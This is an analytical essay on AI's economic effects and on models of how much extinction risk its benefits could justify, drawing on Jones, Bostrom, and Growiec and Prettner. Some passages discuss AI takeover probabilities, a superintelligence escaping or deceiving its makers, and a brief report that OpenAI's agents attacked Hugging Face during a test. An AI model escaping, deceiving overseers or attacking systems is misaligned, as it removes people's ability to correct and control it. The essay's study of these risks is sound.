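The Forecasting Research Institute's experts think rapid AI progress would make a catastrophe much more likely, but abundance also depends on rapid progress. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, so it doubles about every 23 years. Some forecasters think AI could bring explosive growth, with world output growing by about 30 percent a year or more and doubling in less than three years. Others expect AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point to growth.

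### How growth could explode

A shortage of workers normally limits how much investment can increase output. If a bakery buys a second oven but cannot hire a second baker, the oven stands idle. A machine that could also do the baker's job would remove this limit, and the owner could keep spending the profits on more machines.

Suppose a company owns 1,000 robot workers. Each costs $100,000 and earns $50,000 a year after electricity and repairs. If the company reinvests 60 percent of these earnings, it can buy 300 more robots in the first year and 390 in the second. The fleet grows by 30 percent a year and reaches about 13,800 after ten years, without the company hiring anyone.

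Automated research would speed up this growth. If AI researchers raise each robot's earnings by 10 percent a year, the fleet grows by 30 percent in the first year, 33 percent in the second and 71 percent in the tenth. By the end of that tenth year, the company has about 48,000 robots, each earning 2.6 times as much as the first ones did at the start.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) models the extreme case in which machines do all research with the equation dA/dt = K × A^φ. A is the stock of ideas, K is the amount of machinery, and φ measures how much existing ideas help in finding new ones. If φ is above zero, each discovery makes the next one easier and growth can explode. The evidence suggests ideas are getting harder to find, so φ is probably negative. But growth could still explode if machines did every task, because the number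 of machines doing research would keep multiplying.

The robot example assumes that customers keep paying the same price no matter how much the robots produce. Across a whole economy, this is plausible only if robots can produce everything people want, in roughly the right proportions.

### Why the slowest tasks could hold growth back

Aghion, B. Jones and C. Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Mozart's day. As factories make other goods more cheaply, concerts take up a larger share of spending.

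Suppose a cake takes one hour to bake and one hour to deliver, and a firm's staff work a total of 100 hours a day. The firm can sell 50 cakes a day. If the ovens start running themselves, the bakers can make deliveries too, and the firm can sell 100. Sales cannot rise further, however fast the ovens become. Similarly, if tasks that take half of all spending became free and the rest did not improve, the economy's output would at most double, as long as people needed both kinds of task in fixed proportions.

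The limit disappears if machines can also make the deliveries. It loosens if the drivers get faster, or if customers will collect their own cakes for a lower price. Economists measure this willingness to switch by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero when people need things in fixed proportions, and higher when they readily switch to whatever becomes cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much total output would rise if machines did some tasks at no cost while the output of all other tasks stayed the same. If the free tasks used to take a share s of spending, total output is multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

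| Elasticity σ | Gain if software becomes free (2% of spending) | Gain if cognitive work becomes free (33%) | Gain if half of all spending becomes free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, so in their calculation free cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. That seems too low, because their formula keeps the amount of other work fixed, as if people whose work was automated never took other jobs. If they did the remaining jobs as well as the people already in them, the gain would be closer to 50 percent. Programmers would need time to retrain as nurses, for example, so the gain would start low and grow as people retrained.

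The history of computers supports the bottleneck argument. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide what to calculate. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car and the internet. But none of those technologies could do every human task, so we can't infer from this record what would happen if one could.

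Jones and Tonetti estimate how fast the bottlenecks might disappear. They find that since 1950, machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If that continues, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite growth is impossible in practice, so the model stops being useful at that point.

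These numbers are preliminary and depend on what the economists call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1.

The last few tasks to be automated matter a great deal in this model. If machines did 95 percent of the work for free and σ was 0.3, output would rise about 3.6-fold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5 percent, such as running a kindergarten or calming a patient with dementia at night. If machines could do those jobs too, the pace of human improvement would no longer limit growth.

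Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), thinks bottlenecks explain most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects automation sooner, and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. In a model described in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth could explode despite bottlenecks if automation advanced quickly enough.

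The final bottleneck may be people checking the machines' work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human oversight could hold growth back even if AI did 99 percent of everything else. Companies could escape this limit by checking less, so competition might push them to cut the oversight that does most to keep AI safe. Bottlenecks can also delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harm. Jones points out that if production depends on every link in a chain, someone who uses AI to break one link, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage.

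### Low estimates and "normal technology"

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI". He assumed that AI could help with about a fifth of all work tasks, and that companies would find it profitable to use for about a quarter of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. If AI cut the cost of each of these tasks by about 14.4 percent, productivity would rise by about 0.66 percent (0.046 × 0.144) over the whole decade.

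Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, but he based his assumptions on the AI of the early 2020s and left out the possibility that AI would speed up science. Jones and Tonetti note that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and put the gain at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate. Neither estimate is a forecast for machines that can do every job.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject that scenario for the coming decades. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they distinguish inventing an AI method from building useful products with it and from getting people to change how they work. Electric motors did little for factory productivity for decades, until owners redesigned factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, which would disappoint people who hope for abundance soon but give society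 more time to respond than many pessimists expect.

Their argument is convincing for hospitals and other organisations that cannot safely change everything at once. It is weaker for new companies, which have no old routines to replace. If AI could run a whole company, new companies run this way could take customers from rivals that were slower to adapt. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, likewise argue that AI would stop being a normal technology once it could replace people in all essential tasks.

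Most forecasters expect growth between Acemoglu's estimate and explosive growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with a record of accuracy, and the public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2 percent. Experts expected only about 4 percent even if AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks. Over 25 years, 4 percent growth would multiply output by 2.7, while explosive growth of 30 percent would multiply it by about 700.

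Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree much more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about when it will arrive, so better tests of AI models are unlikely to settle the disagreement. The experts may be right that bottlenecks will persist, but their 4 percent figure is for AI that surpasses people at many tasks, not AI that replaces them at all tasks, so it does not rule out explosive growth later.

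### What the economy shows so far

Growiec and colleagues write that by September 2026, AI's economic effects had been disappointing outside a few fields such as coding and telemarketing. They suggest that companies are still reorganising, and that productivity often dips before a new technology raises it. This is plausible, but it makes the optimistic view hard to test, because weak results now are consistent with both a coming boom and no boom.

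Experiments show larger effects on single tasks. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) reviews studies in which AI made writers and customer service staff more productive, especially those with less skill or experience. But Ruan also cites Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), who found that workers adopted chatbots quickly with little effect on their earnings or recorded hours. Many people evidently use AI without producing much more, or produce more without being paid more.

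In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread loss of jobs, but found that an employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had widened to 19 percent. Employers may be using AI for the simple work that beginners used to learn from, which would also leave fewer experienced workers later. But exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so AI may not have caused the whole gap.

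A productivity boost from AI might not last. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI will be more like the light bulb or the microscope. The light bulb made people more productive as it spread but stopped adding to growth once everyone had it. The microscope keeps adding to growth because scientists use it to make further discoveries. Using AI to speed up customer service is more like the light bulb, so a lasting boost to growth depends mainly on whether AI can do research.

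### Why labour's share could fall

Workers now receive roughly 60 percent of American output, mostly as wages. Aghion and his co-authors show that workers could keep a large share even if machines took over nearly every task. If the remaining human tasks were scarce and essential, people would pay a lot for them.

In slides for a talk also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) uses radiologists as an example. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. Jones expects Uber drivers to do worse, since a self-driving car can do everything they are paid for.

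If AI could do every essential task, no employer would pay a person much more than it cost to run a machine that did the same job. Growiec and colleagues expect labour's share of income to fall towards zero in that case. They think more of the income would eventually go to owners of computers and robots than to owners of AI software, because software is cheap to copy and hardware remains scarce.

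Wages can rise even if workers' share of output falls. Suppose output is 100 and workers receive 60. If output triples and their share falls to 10 percent, they receive 30. If output grows tenfold, the same 10 percent gives them 100. Explosive growth could therefore make workers richer, though the owners of machines would gain far more, while moderate growth with the same automation could make workers poorer.

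Ownership is far more concentrated than the ability to work. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Growiec and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If most income came from shares and machines, incomes would become about as unequal as ownership unless governments intervened.

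### Ways to share the gains

A universal basic income would give everyone a regular payment with no conditions. Paying everyone the same amount leaves the gap between rich and poor unchanged in dollars, so the effect on inequality depends largely on who funds the payments. Growiec and colleagues favour a tax on income from capital, including computers and robots.

Suppose a country produces $75,000 per person a year and 40 percent of that goes to owners of capital. A 25 percent tax on their capital income could fund a yearly payment of about $7,500 per person. If output tripled and capital's share rose to 80 percent, the same tax could fund $45,000. Such payments would therefore be far easier to afford when people needed them most. But this calculation leaves out existing taxes on capital, and high rates could discourage investment or drive it abroad.

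Universal basic capital would instead give each person a stake in companies or in a public fund that owned shares in them. Payments would rise automatically with profits, whereas owners could lobby to keep a basic income from growing. Growiec and colleagues say people must not be able to sell their stakes, because ownership would otherwise soon become concentrated again. This rule would protect people from selling too cheaply, but it would also stop them from selling to start a business or pay for an operation.

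Other economists have proposed taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. The tax could raise money while AI companies earn large profits from software. But if software becomes cheap and most of the income goes to hardware, as Growiec and colleagues expect, it would eventually raise very little.

All of these plans work better if countries cooperate, because a company can move its data centres to a country that asks it to contribute less. Basing a company's contributions on its sales in each country would give it less reason to move, since most of its customers would stay where they are. This would also help countries that buy AI services from abroad and have few data centres of their own to tax.

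Musk's "universal high income" lacks most of these elements. It needs a source of money and a rule that increases the payment as income from the machines grows. Cheques from the American government would not help a Kenyan who lost a call-centre job to an American AI system. And if governments no longer needed their citizens as workers or soldiers, people would need some protection against a later government stopping the payments. A legal right to a share of capital might protect them better, although a government could abolish that too.

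Karger and colleagues found that experts and the public differ on redistribution. Experts strongly favour targeted help such as retraining, while the public also supports a basic income and guaranteed jobs. Retraining would do little for people if machines could also do the jobs they had trained for.

### Whether growth should be the goal

Some critics think pursuing growth is itself dangerous. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that an economy devoted to endless growth rewards AI companies for putting speed and profit ahead of safety. They fear that a superintelligence trained to pursue growth might treat people as resources to exploit. More efficient AI might not save energy, because people often consume more when production becomes cheaper.

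O'Neill and colleagues propose that economies aim to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits, instead of producing as much as possible. Under their proposal, governments would cap the energy that data centres use and favour AI tools over agents that act on their own. Companies developing AI could become non-profits, or countries could develop it together in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. They would also use the gains from AI to pay for guaranteed jobs in fields such as education and mental health, because a basic income alone might leave people without a purpose.

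Their concern about purpose has some support. They compared job satisfaction in 417 occupations with two estimates of which ones machines could take over. In the 2013 estimates, the jobs most at risk were less satisfying. In the 2023 estimates, which included language models, that pattern weakened or reversed. But these are estimates of what machines could do, and a teacher who uses AI for marking, for example, may enjoy the job more.

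The link between growth and misalignment is less convincing. Developers train models to complete tasks and satisfy users, and a model can acquire an unintended goal without being told to maximise national output. A system told to secure enough for everyone could also go wrong, for example by taking control of the food supply to prevent hunger. Ending the profit motive would not end dangerous competition either. Governments ran the nuclear arms race, and the Soviet Union's planned economy produced the Chernobyl disaster.

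O'Neill and colleagues argue more convincingly that profit gives companies a reason to rush. A limit on computing power could slow that race whether or not a country gave up growth. Some of AI's greatest benefits may also need little growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that better health could matter more to people than any increase in output.

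Poor countries still need growth, and the post-growth movement mainly criticizes growth in rich ones. Dividing today's world output equally would give each person about $14,000 a year, less than a fifth of the American average. If the world economy stopped growing, poor countries could catch up only if rich ones accepted very large cuts in income, and few voters in rich countries would likely agree to that.

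## How much risk the benefits could justify

Explosive growth would make people hundreds of times richer within a generation. The chance of extinction worth accepting for that growth depends on how much better life becomes as people get richer. A family's first refrigerator improves its life far more than its tenth, while extinction would take away everything the family has.

### Growth against a yearly risk of extinction

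In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(0.1T), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−0.01T). Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off works, not to predict anything.

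To compare growth with risk, he needs to know what a year of life is worth. Americans typically value one at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Running the AI for its first year therefore brings an expected loss of 6 percent of a year's consumption (1 percent risk × 6) and a gain of 10 percent. The gain is larger at first, but the trade gets worse as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. Society should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

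How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Years society should run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57 percent | 4% |
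| 3 | 2.4 | 27 percent | 2% |

So a society with logarithmic utility should accept a one in three chance of extinction, and a society with γ of 2 should accept only about one in 25. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption, while the gain is only 10 percent, so neither society should switch the AI on.

The difference arises because wellbeing has an upper limit when γ is above 1. If today's average American consumption is set to 1 and death counts as zero, Jones's formula for γ = 2 makes a person's wellbeing 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. Wellbeing is 6 today and would approach 7 with unlimited wealth. That is a gain of at most a sixth, so it makes no sense to risk much for it. With logarithmic utility, wellbeing has no upper limit, and a large enough increase in wealth can justify almost any gamble.

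Jones finds that last conclusion unappealing, and most economists use values of γ above 1. But economists estimate γ from how people save and take risks at ordinary incomes, which is weak evidence about what people would pay for goods nobody has invented yet.

The model also suggests that poorer people should accept more risk than richer people. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average would not accept even a 1 percent risk for the same growth. The people who run AI companies are much richer than that, so on this model they should be the most cautious, unless they expect to gain something other than consumption.

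### Why longer life matters more than riches

Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk on the day society adopts the AI. He asks how large that risk could be before society should refuse. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years.

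| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, going from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, while doubling life expectancy raises it by 24 points. This is because each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, but an extra year of life is worth about as much as any other year. Jones says that lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units", since both concern the chance of being alive.

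Medicine is therefore the strongest part of the optimists' case, because a cure for ageing might justify a lot of risk, while luxuries such as a castle for everyone would justify very little.

In this model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI does not lengthen life and raises it if AI does. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, the acceptable risk without longer lives falls from 7 to 3 percent, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. With longer lives, it rises from 30 to 91 percent. Jones explains the increase with a simpler example. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population doubles, so someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept a 50 percent risk of extinction for this.

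The result depends on population as much as on longevity. If Earth could feed only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived would stay the same. People alive today would still gain, but someone who counted all future lives equally would have little reason to take the risk.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious answer. In their model, disaster requires that someone builds AI that can do every job (probability p1) and that it takes over the important decisions (p2). Then either its goals are wrong from the start (p3), or they start out right and later go wrong in a way nobody can correct (p4). The chance of doom is therefore p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4, which is about 19 percent if all four probabilities are one half.

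These steps matter because people with similar estimates of doom can expect very different benefits. In Growiec and Prettner's model, explosive growth requires an AI takeover, since slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. If all four probabilities are one half, the chance of a takeover that goes well is only 6 percent. In another of their examples, the chance of doom is 15 percent, but the chance of a takeover that goes well is 65 percent. The second gamble is clearly better, although a survey question about extinction alone would barely distinguish them.

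Growiec and Prettner then ask what risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept to raise growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. They discount the future by 3 percent a year. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept a 45 percent risk. The limit falls to 0.28 percent with γ at 1.5, which they consider realistic, and to about one in 87,000 with γ at 2.

These last two figures look too low. They fit a model in which people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive, which would be right only if a person could live on roughly a dollar a year. In that model, wellbeing today is so close to its ceiling that growth could add almost nothing. If people instead consume 100 times what they need, the same formula gives a limit of about 6 percent with γ at 1.5, and about half a percent with γ at 2. These are still low limits, but the first is similar to Jones's.

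The planner would also accept certain extinction, provided it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a 3 percent discount rate, everything after that date counts for only 0.28 percent of the total. Few people who care about humanity's future would accept this, which suggests they would reject how little weight the discount rate gives to the distant future. Growiec and Prettner's comparison also covers growth but not longer lives, the benefit that made the biggest difference in Jones's model.

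### What it would be worth paying for safety

Society can also spend money to reduce the risk, which is the subject of Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). The figures in his earlier paper already imply a large sum. If a 40-year-old's remaining life is worth about $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to her, which is more than a year of American output per person.

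Spending 1 percent of US output on AI safety, or roughly $850 per person, would pay for itself if it cut the risk of extinction by about one part in 12,000. This estimate counts only people alive now and does not depend on γ.

It is hard to know what the money would buy, because safety research has few experienced people and a sudden increase in funding might pay for a lot of poor work. But the reduction in risk needed to justify the spending is so small that a sceptic could reject it only by thinking that extra research is almost useless or that the original risk is tiny. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world now spends far too little, and this seems right even if their limits on acceptable risk are too strict.

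### Where Bostrom's 97 percent comes from

Jones's model lets AI double life expectancy. Bostrom starts from a much larger gain. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would stop ageing and so give them his 1,400 years instead. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

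which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. At 97 percent almost everyone's life would end at once, but the remaining 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 they would give up.

His general formula for the highest acceptable risk is

1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

Here m0 is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m1 is the yearly chance after a successful launch. If the yearly chance of dying stays constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance, so m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400. The quality of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. If life became twice as good in addition to longer, the limit would rise from 97 to almost 99 percent.

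If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest justifiable risk would fall to 1 − 40/60, or one third. The 97 percent figure therefore depends on a cure for ageing that nobody has shown to be possible. But by the same argument, even a 20-year gain could justify a very high risk.

The formula also gives a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as a year of life next year. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, as Bostrom does in many of his later calculations, the limit falls from 97 to about 44 percent.

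Some people also value the 1,400th year less than the 40th. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. He accounts for this with a formula from health economics, but it discounts later years only mildly and lowers the simple limit on acceptable risk only to about 93 percent. Someone who considered 1,400 years just twice as good as 40 would refuse any risk above 50 percent.

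### Choosing when to launch

Few people want to launch a dangerous system immediately if they could make it safer first. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at the ordinary rate. In his basic model, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r),

where r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. (If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g).) Starting from a 50 percent risk, his formulas give these delays:

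| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | With a 3% discount rate | With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 22 years | None |
| 5% | 9 years | 15 years | 6 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 11 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

In the basic model, both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. Launching now gives each person a 50 percent chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits. If research cuts the risk by 2 percent a year, a launch after a year's wait would have a 51 percent chance of success, but about 2.5 percent of people would have died in the meantime, so the overall chance would fall to 49.7 percent. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the same wait raises the overall chance to 53.6 percent, and it is worth waiting nine years in total. If it cuts the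 risk by 90 percent a year, the risk falls to about 1 percent in less than two years, and waiting longer would add little.

Discounting usually favours delay, because it shrinks the value of distant centuries but leaves the next few decades, which a failed launch would destroy, at nearly full value. A better life after launch favours launching sooner, since each year of waiting is another year of the worse life. But this effect is limited, because people must survive the launch to enjoy the better life. With a discount rate of 3 percent and risk falling by 10 percent a year, the best delay would still be about three and a half years even if life after launch were infinitely better.

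As these assumptions change, the delay in the slowest case goes from zero to 22 years and back to zero. We cannot determine the right discount rate by experiment, and nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the chance of extinction. The launch dates these models produce therefore depend mostly on their assumptions.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's more detailed model separates developing superintelligence from putting it to use. Until such a system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once they have it, he expects a "safety windfall": some weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown as they run out of easy problems. They could examine the actual system, increase its abilities gradually and use it to help with the research.

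If this is right, a month of waiting adds the most safety just after the system exists. In many versions of the model, the best policy includes a pause of a few months or years at that point, and in some it includes hurrying to get there. Bostrom sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", like a ship that crosses the open sea quickly and then slows down near the dock, where a mistake is most likely and the captain can see what to avoid.

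In another version, Bostrom lets developers test the system as they go. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 80 percent of the time, so the tests can expose a very dangerous system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. He stresses that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

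Pausing just before release is less safe than the harbour metaphor suggests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a superintelligence might likewise escape or deceive its makers before anyone decided to release it. Competition could also cut the pause short. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer pause only for as long as its lead lasts, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up and cannot become a permanent ban. But he thinks the current lead is only a few months, and the best pause in his models is often longer. A developer that rushed to reach this stage might then be unable to slow down.

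He worries that a badly run pause could drive research underground, move it into military programmes or become a permanent ban. These dangers are real, but they depend on how governments design a pause, and his calculations do not include them.

### What the calculation leaves out

Besides future generations, Bostrom leaves out digital minds that might matter morally and other questions he calls "arcane", such as whether we live in a simulation. In his models, a successful launch gives everyone a longer life, and the worst result is death. Life under a government that used superintelligence to keep its subjects alive in misery would be worse than death, and a serious chance of it would lower the acceptable risk.

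Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of doom could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 95 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then pass his simple test, since the average would be 70 years, well above 40. If nobody knew who would survive, each person would face the same odds as in a gamble with a 95 percent chance of extinction, but most people would still call the launch mass murder. Average life expectancy cannot be the only thing that matters when a decision benefits some people by killing others.

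Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. But he also offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a practical lesson, so readers can fairly judge the argument as advice.

### Living longer without superintelligence

Bostrom accepts that the case for launching superintelligence early is weaker if medicine can slow ageing without it. If we became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of us would still be alive.

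By his formulas, if people could expect another 200 years without superintelligence, the best delay would rise from 9 years to 24, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to 4 percent. This assumes no discounting and a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year.

Bostrom tests some cases like this but never estimates how likely they are. This is a significant gap because he compares launching superintelligence with a world in which most people still die at about the ages they do now. Specialised AI, such as the systems that already predict protein shapes, might speed up medicine without the dangers of a system that outperforms people at everything. Bostrom replies that new treatments need long trials and then time to reach billions of people, so he doubts that near-superintelligent AI would reduce deaths quickly. He is probably right about the next few years. His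 reply is less convincing over several decades, and a cure for ageing designed by a superintelligence would also need trials.

### Descendants and humanity as such

Many people would give up some of their own years so that humanity could continue. Bostrom discusses grandparents who want advanced AI launched later for their grandchildren's sake, but points out that young people who love their grandparents may want it launched earlier. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this covers only love between people already alive, while he also cares about future generations.

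A fairly small concern for humanity's survival can greatly change how long people should wait before launching advanced AI. In the same example, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls each year by 10 percent of its current level. If people would give up a tenth of their expected remaining years to make humanity's survival more likely, they should wait about 20 years instead of 9, which would lower the risk at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

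A defender of Bostrom can point out that people rarely make such sacrifices. Birth rates are falling, and governments spend far more on today's citizens than on those of the distant future. But people can care less about future generations and still care about them to some degree. A government that buries nuclear waste deep underground, for example, is paying to protect people who have not been born.

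Some philosophers go further and reject the person-affecting view. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* argues that, when all else is equal, we are required to create people who would have good lives. If so, the loss of happy future generations is another reason to prevent extinction. This requirement wouldn't oblige everyone to have children, because parents give up time, money and sleep, so all else is seldom equal. The argument counts more strongly against extinction, which would prevent every future life.

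Even someone who cares only about the living may see extinction as worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones treats a one in ten chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is 10 percent either way. He admits that many people disagree and that their view could lead to lower limits on risk. Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason for seeing extinction as worse, which is that a family or a people can recover from individual deaths by having more children, but not from extinction.

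### Old and young

An average also hides conflicts among people alive now. In the same example, without discounting, an 80-year-old with 8 years left should want an immediate launch despite the 50 percent risk. A 20-year-old with 60 years left should prefer to wait almost 13 years, by which time the 80-year-old would probably be dead.

Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an early launch, because old, sick and poor people gain most from one. What he calls the "full cup" view would favour a later launch. It holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little, so the old have already had their share and an early launch mainly endangers the young.

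Bostrom rejects the full-cup view, arguing that old age seems less worth having mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would put their grandchildren at risk to live longer, since the patients were considering giving up only their own time.

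### Who may accept the risk for everyone

Häggström's deepest objection is that Bostrom replaces what people want with what would give them the most good years. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused and that a wiser version of them would take the gamble. He does not oppose all paternalism, but he rejects it for a policy that could give people a 95 percent chance of dying in return for a chance at a very long life. In a 2025 paper, "Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything", he argues for informed consent instead.

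Governments already expose people to risks that some of them reject. They build roads without asking every pedestrian, knowing that drivers will kill some of them. But a road kills few of the people who live near it and benefits most of them, and voters can have it closed if it proves too dangerous. An AI launch that killed everyone would leave nobody to change the policy or receive compensation.

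People who want an early launch can answer that delay also kills people who did not consent to it. A woman of 80 never agreed to a ban that might deprive her of a cure. This is a fair reason to count her interests, but it does not give her a right to the launch. A dying patient may accept a great risk for herself because she will bear it, but we do not normally let her demand a treatment that has a one in ten chance of killing everyone else in the hospital, even if it is her only hope.

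If the people building advanced AI decide how much risk to take, they could take more than the average person would. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the decision, and think their careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. These leaders might also feel forced to gamble because a rival would otherwise do so first.

A worldwide vote would be fairer, but a majority of older voters could impose the risk on the young, and children and future generations would have no vote. Voters would also need an honest estimate of the danger, and experts disagree too much to provide one. People could instead vote on conditions for any launch, such as the highest acceptable risk and who outside the company must measure it. That would give them a say before a finished system and close competition made it much harder to refuse.

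## Whether faster progress raises or lowers the total risk

Jones's and Bostrom's models treat humanity as safe from extinction for as long as it delays advanced AI. But nuclear weapons and laboratories that can make viruses more dangerous already exist, so humanity would face risks even if progress stopped. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Stanford economist Philip Trammell and former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that the rate of technological progress that minimises total risk is therefore "typically positive" and may easily be high.

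### Less time at each dangerous level

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and humanity must pass through two dangerous levels to reach a safe one.

| Level of technology | Hazard per year | Years at normal speed | Hazard added | Years at double speed | Hazard added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 0.2% | 50 | 0.10 | 25 | 0.05 |
| 2 (more dangerous) | 1% | 50 | 0.50 | 25 | 0.25 |
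| 3 (safe) | 0 | No limit | 0 | No limit | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.60 | | 0.30 |

At normal speed, humanity's chance of survival is e^(−0.6), or about 55 percent. Doubling the speed halves the time at each level, which halves the cumulative risk and raises the chance of survival to about 74 percent.

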